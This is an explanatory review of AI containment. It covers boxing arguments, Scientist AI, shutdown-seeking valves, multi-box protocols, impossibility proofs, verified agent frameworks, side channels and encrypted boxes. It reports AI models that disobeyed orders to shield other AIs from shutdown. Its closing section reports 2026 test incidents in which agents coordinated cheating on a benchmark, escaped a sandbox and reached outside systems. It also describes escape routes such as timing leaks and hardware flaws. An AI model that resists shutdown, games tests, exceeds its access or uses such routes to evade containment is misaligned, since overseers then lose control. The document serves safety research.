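Bostrom also raised a problem of timing. People need to give the system good goals while they can still change them, since a superintelligence with other goals would have a reason to resist the change. But a system that is not yet intelligent may be unable to represent what people mean by a good outcome. If people use the confinement only to collect drug designs, they may miss the chance to correct the system's goals.

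Finding out that an AI's goals are bad is not enough. Yudkowsky's list includes a case in which a laboratory uses a tool for reading its AI's thoughts and discovers that the system is planning to kill everyone. The staff refuse to run it, but they still don't know how to build a powerful system that is *not* planning to kill everyone, and another laboratory may run its own system two years later. *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online*, a forum post on how Bostrom presented the problem, makes the race between developers the main objection to boxing. It argues that people want a friendly AI quickly so that they have one before somebody else makes an unfriendly one, and that a box that never fails does not help with this.

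One answer is that the owners can keep control of the off switch. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes two sceptics who make similar arguments. Brian Clegg, who reviewed the book, wanted more thought given to cutting the electricity, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected people to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. These are serious options while the system is still inside its box. The laboratory could delete its oracle after the last question, and then the oracle's goals would no longer matter. But the staff need to know that something is wrong before they use the switch, and switching off the oracle does not withdraw a drug that people are already taking.

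A more interesting reply is that containment could provide the retries that Yudkowsky says alignment lacks. He attributes nearly all the danger to the need to succeed on the first critical try, because a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. He thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. If a container held, the laboratory could build a system, discover that its goals are bad, shut it down and build another. Containment would therefore remove much of the danger if it worked on systems powerful enough for researchers to learn the right lessons from them.

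Yudkowsky would deny that it can work on those systems. He counts an AI as already at the critical try if it has any two-way channel to people and is clever enough to treat them as machinery it can manipulate. Below that level the container provides retries, but he expects many of the worst problems to appear only above it. Testing an AI that has no realistic way to overpower its makers can't show what it would do if it had one. The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If they mostly do, containment is extremely valuable to people working on alignment; otherwise, they learn to handle only the weaker systems.

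Time also limits the value of the retries. Suppose the laboratory needs another five years to learn how to align its system, and its container will hold for ten, but a rival with no container is two years behind. The laboratory then has only two years, however good its container is. Yudkowsky similarly estimates that two years after the leading group can destroy the world, five other groups will be able to as well. *Superintelligence 13* accepts that capability control may only stall a superintelligence until somebody less careful builds another. But it also suggests that this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be almost as useful as an aligned one if people used it well, or could at least help them reach a more stable situation.

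Containment leaves a system's goals unchanged at any level of ability, but the consequences of an escape depend on how capable the system is. An escaped system slightly better than people might behave like a capable criminal, doing serious damage while police, rivals and other AI systems work against it. A takeover would require much more ability. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves open. Someone who thinks that police, rivals and other AI systems could contain an escaped system can accept the whole argument and still expect to survive some failures.

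### Whether to solve alignment or not build at all

People who accept these arguments still disagree about what to do instead. Bostrom concluded that developers must solve the problem of goals before any system becomes superintelligent. In 2022 Yudkowsky also described alignment as a task with a deadline. He rejected the idea that people could decide not to build such systems, because GPUs are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He thought that if the leading companies all held back, they would only delay the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

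He set a low standard for success and would accept an AI that could do something pivotal as long as the chance of it killing more than a billion people was below 50%. He also did not think alignment was impossible. He guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the methods that turned out to work. His concern was that they had no such textbook and were not on course to write one in time.

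By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were calling for the worldwide halt that the earlier list had mentioned only as an exception. *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that their book's thesis, that building a superintelligence would kill everyone, assumes that the world stays roughly as it is and that developers use methods similar to today's. Yudkowsky and Soares still say that alignment could work in principle, but they are much less hopeful about keeping an unaligned AI in a box while using it to produce good outcomes.

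Yampolskiy has a far stricter standard and doubts alignment as well. He argues that there is no such thing as partial safety when human extinction is possible. His example of the control problem is a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. With each step, the car is less likely to do something stupid, but the passenger has less control. Yampolskiy compares the final stage to being a baby with devoted parents, much better off than without them but not in control. The alternative he offers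 is to stay free without such a guardian, which in practice means not building a superintelligence.

His formal argument supports less than this. According to *Impossibility Results in AI*, the proof of uncontrollability covers only explicit control and relies on paradoxes of self-reference, such as an order to disobey, which nobody can either follow or break. The same proof would show that people cannot control other people, or even themselves, and societies already live with such imperfect control. So the proof gives no particular reason to think that a superintelligence is less controllable than a person, and the case for not building one has to rest on how much more damage it could do.

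These conclusions lead to different uses for a container. People who think alignment can be solved will value a container for the time it gives them to work on the system's goals. People who think nobody should build a superintelligence may be happy to contain weaker systems, but they have a reason to distrust any container advertised as strong enough for the next system, because it gives developers an excuse to continue. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought that if people found out alignment was impossible, they might find it easier to agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an unaligned one.

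## Positions that combine containment with changes to the system

Bostrom called capability control temporary and auxiliary, which leaves open what developers should combine it with. One answer is to add containment to whatever other safety measures they have, without changing the system's goals. Some researchers would also change the goals, by training a system to have none, giving it a goal that makes it easier to contain, or letting it rewrite its own goals inside the container until it is safe to release.

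### Containment as one layer among several

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on research priorities for AI safety. They included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and MIRI. Their *Singapore Consensus* (2025) adopts defence in depth, the principle behind Turchin's four levels. It sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they exist.

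Containment appears in a short list of methods for very capable systems that might actively resist control. The three-sentence entry gives two reasons why containment is becoming harder: AI systems increasingly act on their own and use the internet, and outsiders may try to gain access to the models. A container therefore has to prevent theft as well as escape. If somebody copied the laboratory's oracle and ran it elsewhere, the original container would no longer protect anyone. The entry calls in general terms for research into techniques and protocols that protect high-security systems against threats from inside and outside.

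The part on verification suggests using formal verification, a mathematical proof that something meets a specification, on containment measures as well as on code that AI writes. Such a proof gives a complete guarantee only if its assumptions hold. The laboratory might prove that its software lets out nothing except one of ten approved answers, but it would still have to trust the hardware and its own choice of answers. The *Singapore Consensus* acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave. That is a good reason to start with the container, which is much smaller than the model and can be designed to be easy to verify.

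Other items on the list would support containment indirectly. Developers need off switches that work on a system spread across many computers, and ways to divide a system into narrow parts so that people can monitor what passes between them. They also need protocols for supervising models that may be trying to subvert that supervision. Researchers could try to estimate the chance that several safeguards succeed together, and those estimates would replace some of the figures Turchin had to guess.

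The document also cites Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the system it controls. This puts a human gatekeeper at a disadvantage against a superintelligence. But a barrier limits what the system can do, and so reduces the complexity that the gatekeeper has to match.

Containment in this sense leaves the system's goals unchanged, but the rest of the programme would change them through research on specifying what people want and on making systems accept correction. The programme also includes a suggestion to build systems without one of the three properties that together make them hard to control: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but has neither autonomy nor generality, so people can control it easily. For its drug and its theorem,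 the laboratory needs a system with intelligence and probably some generality, but the system might not need autonomy.

### Systems built to have no goals

In 2025, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this kind, called Scientist AI. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the original design combined a model that forms theories about the world with one that answers questions and gives its uncertainty. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed later account in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They contrast their approach with earlier work on oracles, which looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed. They want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

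They worry about goals that nobody specified. Today's models first learn to imitate writing by people, who want to survive and gain influence. Developers then reward the models for answers that evaluators like, which also rewards influencing the evaluators. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. It is not clear what a model would gain from this, but people often protect others like themselves, so Bengio suspects that the models learned it by imitation.

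#### From training data to an answer

The design begins by relabelling the training data, which Bengio's team calls contextualization. A program turns most texts into records of who said what, and when. A record such as "The manufacturer stated in 2019 that the drug is safe" can be true even if the drug is dangerous. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proved statements count as facts. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview, gives the example of an internet flooded with pages claiming that the Earth is flat. A Scientist AI would learn more about the people who make the claim, instead of learning to repeat it as an ordinary model would.

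The system then learns to explain these records. To explain the manufacturer's statement, it has to consider whether the drug is safe. A component called the Explainer also proposes other statements that might explain it, such as "the trial was too short to show liver damage". A second component, the Predictor, estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Training favours explanations that fit all the records and have short descriptions.

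The Predictor can answer a question directly or by weighing several explanations. Suppose the laboratory's molecule has killed cancer cells in a dish, and the staff ask whether it will shrink tumours in patients. The Explainer generates two explanations for the result, that the molecule blocks a particular enzyme or that the sample was contaminated. The Predictor gives the first a 70% probability and the second 30%. It estimates that the molecule has an 80% chance of working if the first is true and a 10% chance if the second is. The answer is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59, or 59%. A real system would average over a sample of explanations, because there are too many to list. The staff would see the explanations as well as the number, so they could check the sample for contamination.

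Before the staff receive the answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely some harm would be with and without their receiving it. People have to define the harm in advance. The guardrail converts the two probabilities to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. If the answer would raise the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the log-odds would rise by about 0.69, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

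#### Why it might have no hidden aims

The relabelling should remove one source of unwanted goals. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, argues that the Predictor has no incentive to imitate the deceptive or self-preserving behaviour in human writing, because it only has to explain why people wrote such things.

A second reason is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a property Bengio's team calls consequence invariance. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its developers must not choose between versions based on what happened after each was used. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an action. The formal condition rules out many preferences about the world, but not all of them. In a toy example from the paper, published predictions push a number left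 or right along a line. A Predictor that met the condition could not steer the number towards +5, because it would have to treat +5 and −5 alike. But it could steer the number towards zero, because swapping left and right leaves zero where it is.

A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. If customers hear the Predictor's forecast that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking hypothetical questions during training, such as how likely the failure would be if the Predictor's forecast were 20%. They say getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

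The third reason is that a Predictor would have to make many coordinated mistakes to carry out a harmful plan. Suppose it acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 dangerous messages to each user as safe, for a total of 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in 100 makes any particular mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only one in 10^20,000 makes them all. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence.

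The theorem compares Predictors that score about equally well on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any such group before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply that fraction. Then

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If *R* is one in a trillion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If *C* is a trillion, the limit is 100%, which is useless. The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar scores, but finding none would not confirm it. Training is also extremely good at finding networks that chance would never produce. The argument holds only if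 training finds accurate Predictors without favouring dangerous ones over equally accurate safe ones.

#### Objections

The most common objection is that an oracle like this is easy to turn into an agent. Anyone can ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the action with the highest probability. Bengio accepts this and plans to do it deliberately. He also recognises that if the laboratory searches a million molecules for the one that the Predictor rates safest, it may find the one whose risk the Predictor underestimates most. He proposes that the Predictor estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions when the reliability is too low. The theorem does not cover agents built this way, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes them as current research.

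With an agent, safety would also depend more on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could hold up against a system searching for loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can use an imperfect definition because nothing in the Predictor's training pushes it to look for loopholes. But an agent that searches for the best action the guardrail will allow is looking for loopholes, even if nobody intended it to.

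*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions whether a Scientist AI would make a useful guardrail for somebody else's untrusted agent. If the guardrail is much weaker than the agent, it cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. If it is about as capable and costs about as much to run, people could use it instead of the agent. This objection is weaker where judging an action is easier than thinking of it, and it does not apply to the laboratory, which could question the Scientist AI directly.

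A network may also contain knowledge that its output does not express. The Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language, which should make a hidden plan harder to conceal, but some of the Predictor's internal knowledge might be impossible to put into words. The paper treats this problem as only partly solved and relies again on the third argument, that even a hidden planner would have to make the same coordinated mistakes.

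There is little experimental evidence so far. Bengio and colleagues specify what the relabelling program must do but not an algorithm for doing it, and their claims about accuracy assume ever more data and computing power. LawZero's claim that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety may be true of an ideal Predictor, but a real one would have to withhold answers when it was unsure, and the laboratory is likely to ask about those cases. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the consequences of success have not been thought through. A Predictor with no goals would have no reason to refuse a dictator's questions, so people would have to control who could use it.

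This changes the system much more than a container does, but it is a smaller task than ambitious alignment because nobody has to give the Predictor good values. It doesn't replace other safeguards, and *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider set of safety measures.

### A system that wants to shut down

Almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. An exception is the goal of shutting down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making this a system's main goal, with useful work as its second choice. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had earlier suggested something similar.

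The system is confined by an inner barrier and a stronger outer one, with a button between them that shuts it down. The developers make the inner barrier weak enough that any ability that would worry them is enough to open it. For example, it could open when the system solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, if those puzzles are easier than manipulating a real person. The system is built to prefer pressing the button to its other tasks, but it cannot reach the button while its abilities are modest, so it designs drugs instead. If it becomes dangerously capable, it opens the inner barrier and shuts itself down before trying the outer one.

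This avoids a weakness of ordinary alarms, which have to catch a system that would try to evade them. Conitzer's system would try to set off the alarm, so the proposal depends on changing the system's goals, but only by putting one simple goal above the rest. The developers can use any alignment method for the goal of being useful, and the valve is meant to limit the damage if they get that goal wrong.

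The goal of shutting down is simple to describe but may still be hard to instil. The system must shut down quickly and without side effects, such as destroying the building to make sure it is off or leaving another AI behind to check that it stays off. Earlier training could also interfere: if the developers have taught the system to complete every task it receives, it might delay the shutdown until it has finished its drug research, and change a great deal in the world to finish it.

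Conitzer gives an informal proof that people using this method would never create a dangerous system if four conditions hold. Any system with dangerous abilities must have a weaker predecessor that can already open the inner barrier. People must test that predecessor before they try anything stronger. The predecessor must go straight to the button, and people must then stop building stronger systems. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single score measures ability, and that a system can open the inner barrier at 50 and becomes dangerous at 80. A model that scores 60 shuts itself down, which warns the developers. But if they jump from a model that scores 45 to one that scores 85, they get no warning. Real systems have many abilities, and the developers would need to anticipate every dangerous one.

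The last condition may be the hardest to meet. A company whose best model keeps switching itself off could restart it behind a stronger inner barrier, and after enough repetitions the valve would no longer protect anyone. Conitzer also worries that if the inner barrier works for years, hospitals may come to depend on the system, which may then reach the button and switch itself off. Conitzer suggests using tests that a system will either pass immediately or never pass.

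These limits make the valve unreliable as the only protection, but it could still be worth adding to others. Even if the developers fail to recognise some dangerous ability, another ability that does open the inner barrier might happen to appear first.

### Boxed systems that check one another

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes leaving the whole task of alignment to the contained systems. It would place several very different superintelligences in separate containers. They could not communicate with people, and they could communicate with one another only by submitting entries to a shared record, which no one else could access. Each system could ask to change its own software or hardware, and the others would vote on whether the change would make it more likely to escape. Once a system thought it had become aligned, it would submit a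 proof along with an automatically generated description of its current state, and the others would try to find a flaw.

A system gains reputation when it judges correctly and loses it when it judges incorrectly. It can leave its box only if it has a high reputation and several other systems with high reputations accept its proof. Negozio assumes that the systems want to get out, so they have a reason to judge honestly. A system also receives a large reward for exposing a hidden message in another system's submission, and the sender is terminated.

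No person decides which judgements are correct, so the protocol selects systems that consistently agree. Like Bostrom's case for questioning several isolated oracles, this relies on dishonest systems finding it hard to settle on the same lie. Suppose two honest systems each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. With ten systems, 200 questions and a cut-off of 66% agreement, the protocol's formula gives at least a 98.9% chance of identifying exactly the honest ones.

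The protocol depends almost entirely on its assumption about dishonest systems, which looks too strong. Two systems that accept every proof will always agree with each other. A more careful dishonest system could judge honestly on 199 questions and lie on the one that would release an ally. It would agree with the honest systems almost as often as they agree with each other, so the protocol would count it as honest. Systems that learned from the same human writing might also make the same mistake about what "aligned" means, without colluding.

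The protocol does not define alignment. Negozio expects the systems to infer the word's meaning from ordinary usage, and relies on a conjecture that extremely intelligent minds converge on the truth. If a superintelligence cannot fully align itself, the protocol runs forever and no system is released.

Containment serves a different purpose here than in the laboratory. The staff get no drug designs or theorems while the systems are boxed, and the systems' goals are supposed to change completely before release. Negozio leaves some of the hardest problems to others, including how to build superintelligences, make them different enough and construct the boxes. Running many superintelligences would take a great deal of computing power and increase the total risk of escape. If each of ten boxes has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly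 10%. The protocol therefore needs more reliable boxes than a project with only one system would.

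## Can the containment hold?

Negozio's protocol, like any containment plan, needs a container that holds. Computer scientists have proved that one kind of perfect containment is impossible, and others have proved that a particular containment program cannot let a forbidden action through. Both results can be correct because they concern different things. Neither covers the hardware or the people who run it. In 2026, AI models under test at several organisations reached external computers that nobody had meant them to reach.

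### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Let *R* be the machine's program and *D* its input, which may be as complex as the state of the world. The strategy needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running *R* on *D* would harm anyone. They prove that no program can do this for every *R* and *D*.

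The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can take every other program, with its input, and always work out whether it will eventually stop or run forever. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. For example, *T* could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture, and stop only if it finds one.
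2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful. *T* itself only calculates, so it cannot hurt anyone.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the answer is "harmful", *T* stops. If the answer is "harmless", *T* never stops.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

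The theorem doesn't show that any particular container must fail, because it only rules out a checker that is right about every program. People can often settle the question for one program without a general method. For example, they can see that a program that prints the date and exits will stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated their argument with busy beavers, which are very simple machines that write as many marks as possible on a tape before stopping. No program can identify all busy beavers, and they noted that even among machines with only five internal states, about 40 had behaviour that nobody had managed to settle. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, which shows that particular cases can be solved even though the general problem remains undecidable.

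The definition of "containable" is also very demanding, since the strategy has to allow every harmless action. If the laboratory blocks every action it cannot show to be safe, it will sometimes block a useful, harmless drug design. By this definition it has then not contained its oracle, even though nobody has been harmed. The laboratory could accept that, as long as it doesn't block nearly everything.

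Applying the theorem to superintelligence also assumes that the machine's language includes at least one operation that harms people. A barrier is meant to remove such operations. A time limit helps too. HaltHarm is hard to judge only because *T* might run forever, so if the staff always cut the power after an hour, they only need to know what can happen within that hour.

Finally, the same kind of theorem applies to ordinary software. Rice's theorem extends Turing's to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, so there is no general method of proving that a phone app will never set off a nuclear war. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this and note that people use their phones anyway, but they doubt that people can assume the same practical safety for a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it comes from how capable the system would be, and the theorem adds little to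 it.

They also consider formal verification, which avoids undecidability by covering only restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They reject it for superintelligence because a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take the whole world as its input. This is a strong objection to verifying the AI, but a much weaker one to verifying the small program that stands between the AI and the world.

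### Proofs about the software around the AI

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) study that smaller program, the agentic framework that carries out an AI's requests to open a file or use a tool. Their proof assumes nothing about the AI's goals or ability. It represents the AI as a procedure with no contents that may at any moment return any request the interface allows. The proof therefore covers both a brilliant, scheming AI and a broken one that makes requests at random.

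At each step the framework is in some state *s*. The AI issues an action *a*, and the framework responds with an event *e* at the boundary with the outside world and moves to a new state *s*′. If the framework refuses the action, *e* is an event with no effect. A policy classes each step (*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) as allowed or forbidden. The proof uses two descriptions of the framework, a simple model *M* with policy *P* and a detailed working version *W* with policy *Q*. It has to establish two things:

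- Every step of *M* obeys *P*, whatever actions the AI issues.
- *W* refines *M*. They start in matching states. From any pair of matching states, each step of *W* has a partner in *M* with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If the partner obeys *P*, the step of *W* obeys *Q*.

The theorem follows. For every sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁, *a*₂, ... and every step *i*,

*Q*(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ₊₁) holds.

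This holds because *W* and *M* start in matching states. Whenever *W* takes a step, *M* has a corresponding step that obeys *P*, so *W*'s step obeys *Q*. Both are then in matching states again, so the same reasoning applies to the next step, whatever the action. A longer or cleverer plan therefore doesn't help the AI violate *Q*.

Moon and Varshney's work does not conflict with the undecidability theorem, because they judge one fixed program and their policy covers what crosses the boundary, which is much easier to define than harm.

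Suppose the laboratory's oracle can only report a number from 1 to 1,000 that identifies a molecule, and the framework's policy is to release one such number per question and do nothing else. A proof that the framework follows this policy would apply even if the oracle were far more capable than the staff expected. A stronger model therefore need not make this layer more likely to fail, at least against attacks through the interface.

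#### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, an agentic framework that is small by design, and modelled its interface with four kinds of action. The policy lets the framework read files only inside one chosen folder, use only tools on an approved list, and run for at most a fixed number of steps. They wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then used Dafny to translate the verified code into runnable Python. When they fed the running program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

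Few programs have proofs like this, because writing them used to take experts a lot of time. Here language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (the word fragments the models read and write), and Dafny checked each path through the program in under three seconds.

A model that writes the specification may look at the code and write a rule that merely describes what the code already does. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property. They also made two flawed versions of each proof, one with most of its content removed and one with a plausible mistake added, and required Dafny to reject both.

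One failure still got past these checks in a second program, which looked up documents before answering. It occurred when Moon and Varshney, for comparison, let the models see the code. Their template for the safety property had no place for this program's own sensitive operations. The models identified the mismatch and left the relevant entry empty, so the property was true only because it applied to nothing. Dafny accepted the proof and both sabotage tests gave the expected result, even though no rule covered the sensitive operations.

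#### What lies outside the proof

The guarantee assumes that the AI can affect the outside world only through the modelled interface, which the theorem cannot establish. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity. If the AI can affect the world through a flaw in the operating system or the processor, the theorem is still true but gives the laboratory no protection. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade, and recommend putting a sandbox underneath the verified layer.

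The proof doesn't cover timing either. Suppose the oracle can choose the second within an hour when its number comes out. The number carries about ten bits, but a choice among 3,600 seconds carries nearly 12. More than half of the information would leak through the timing, even though the software released only an approved number. The laboratory can close this particular leak by releasing every answer on the hour.

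A wide interface can also make the proof nearly useless. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof shows only that the AI ran commands. Moon and Varshney conclude that the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow the framework's designers make the interface. A developer who wants a useful agent will be under pressure to make it wide.

The proof doesn't cover whether what the AI tells people is true. The policy may permit "molecule 417" as an answer even if that molecule is a slow poison. Truthfulness, deception and manipulation are deliberately out of scope because the policy checks an action's form, not its meaning. People also have to trust Dafny, which checks the proof, and proof checkers can have bugs.

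Moon and Varshney argue that the remaining uncertainty is whether the running system matches its formal description, and that this depends on engineering effort, not on how capable the AI is. Their argument is fair for the verified layer, but the layers below it contain a lot of unverified code, and a more capable AI is better at finding flaws there.

### Building the rest of the container

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues sorted containment measures for those other layers into three levels by how much inconvenience researchers would tolerate.

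| Level | Examples | When researchers might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes | They do not expect to reach human-level AI soon |
| Medium | Stopping the system from building up knowledge of its researchers between runs, independent live supervision, specialised hardware | They may have a human-level system, but also have competitors |
| Heavy | A few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, encrypted computation, a data centre in a very inaccessible place | They are dealing with a superintelligence |

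Light containment was already weak when Babcock and colleagues reviewed it. Every major sandboxing and virtual machine product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that are easy for people to find, but saw no reason to expect the products to resist something more intelligent. They recommended dissimilar layers of containment and suggested using physical isolation, restricted programming languages, operating system limits and software that imitates a processor one instruction at a time.

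AI is awkward to contain because it needs many computers working together. Each computer must run both the untrusted AI and a more privileged program that enforces the rules, and the computers must be connected to one another but not to the internet. They also need GPUs, which are a particular worry because the software that controls them is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. A flaw in that software could be serious.

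Babcock and colleagues also recommended tripwires, which are automatic alarms like Turchin's, but warned that staff may ignore or disable one that seems to go off for no reason.

#### Air gaps and side channels

An air gap removes the network connection, but people still carry things across it. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site whose control systems had no direct internet connection. It probably arrived on a removable drive. The laboratory has to bring in questions and software updates and take out answers, and each of these crossings needs its own rules.

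Side channels can leak information without a person's help. They include timing, heat, radio waves, sound, light and the amount of power the machine draws. Engineers can block these signals with shielding, filtered power supplies and distance. They can also make the machine do the same work on the same schedule whatever it is computing, so that the signals carry no information. This wastes computing power but still works if the shielding has a gap.

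A side channel needs a receiver, which in the laboratory could be an ordinary device that somebody forgot to remove. Even a slow leak matters if it lasts, because a channel that leaks one bit an hour delivers 8,760 bits in a year, enough for about 180 words of plain text. The laboratory could limit the total by running the oracle for an afternoon and then deleting it, which fits Turchin's advice to ask only a limited number of questions.

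#### Cryptographic boxes

In 2010 Paul Christiano suggested a box that would rely on homomorphic encryption rather than shielding. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A toy version handles only addition. Someone hides the numbers 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 50 and 20, which gives 53 and 24. A computer that doesn't know the secret numbers adds these to get 77. The person who knows them subtracts their sum, 70, to get the answer, 7. Real schemes are much more secure and can also multiply. Addition and multiplication together are enough to carry out any computation.

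If the laboratory ran its oracle in this way, the hardware would handle only encrypted numbers and perform the same operations in the same order whatever the oracle was working out. An oracle without the key would not know what its own reasoning looked like after encryption, so it could not choose a thought to produce a particular radio signal or trigger a particular flaw in the processor. Christiano imagined using such a box to hold an unfriendly AI until it produced a design that a program could certify as friendly. Whoever holds the key controls which answers are decrypted, but encryption does not make a decrypted answer any less persuasive.

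The obstacle is that encrypted computation is slow. Babcock and colleagues list it among the heavy measures, which sacrifice a great deal of speed and usefulness. If encryption made the oracle 10,000 times slower, an answer that took one second would take nearly three hours, and one that took a day would take 27 years. The actual slowdown depends on the method and the hardware, but it has been large enough to limit encrypted computation to programs much smaller than a leading AI model. A cryptographic box could still suit a small system, or one very important question.

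#### Standards for secure data centres

The best-known security standards for AI data centres come from concern about theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND set out five security levels for protecting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, and level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

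Many measures against the theft of model weights also help with containment, including isolated networks, few entry points and careful vetting of staff. But limiting outgoing traffic protects weights much better than it blocks messages. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up eight trillion bits. If the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a million bits per second, copying the model out takes about three months, which gives the guards plenty of time to notice. The same connection can send a 20,000-bit page of text in a fiftieth of a second. So a data centre could be very good at protecting weights and still be a poor container for a system whose danger lies in what it writes. Unlike a thief, the AI is also already running on the hardware that the guards are protecting.

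### Keeping a system ignorant of people

Chalmers wanted a sealed system to know nothing about its makers. Babcock and colleagues similarly advised researchers not to give the AI books on psychology, negotiation or salesmanship, manuals for the software and hardware it runs on, or personal information about themselves. Relying on secrets like these is bad practice in ordinary computer security because attackers usually find them out. Babcock and colleagues thought it was more promising for containment, since researchers control everything the AI learns from. Their example was DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, whose environment consisted only of the game.

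Training on human writing makes most of that advice ineffective. A present-day language model has probably been trained on psychology books, sandbox manuals and published papers on AI containment before anyone tries to contain it. Removing the obvious books would not help much, because novels and forum arguments also show how people persuade one another. Removing all writing that reveals anything about people would leave very little to train on.

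Retraining from scratch on chemistry alone might produce an oracle that has almost no information about people, and that could be worth trying for the laboratory's drug. But the system would be much narrower and might not understand a question in plain English. Withholding information about people also conflicts with alignment, as Babcock and colleagues had already noticed. A system needs that information to learn what people value, but it could also use it to manipulate them.

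The staff can still withhold particular facts, such as their names, the layout of the building, what the monitors look for and anything that happened after the training data ends. They can also wipe the oracle's memory between runs so that it doesn't learn which of them is easiest to persuade. They would be sensible to assume that it understands people in general and to try to keep it from learning about them as individuals.

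### The incidents of 2026

The 2026 cases all happened during tests of whether models could break into computers, and the developers had switched off some of the safeguards that their public products have.

- **OpenAI.** According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that coordinated their cheating on the ExploitGym benchmark used previously unknown flaws in July to get out of a sandbox that the company had tested, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, after which OpenAI paused part of its training.
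- **Anthropic.** A misconfiguration left a test environment connected to the internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports, after which the company stopped all its tests of this kind.
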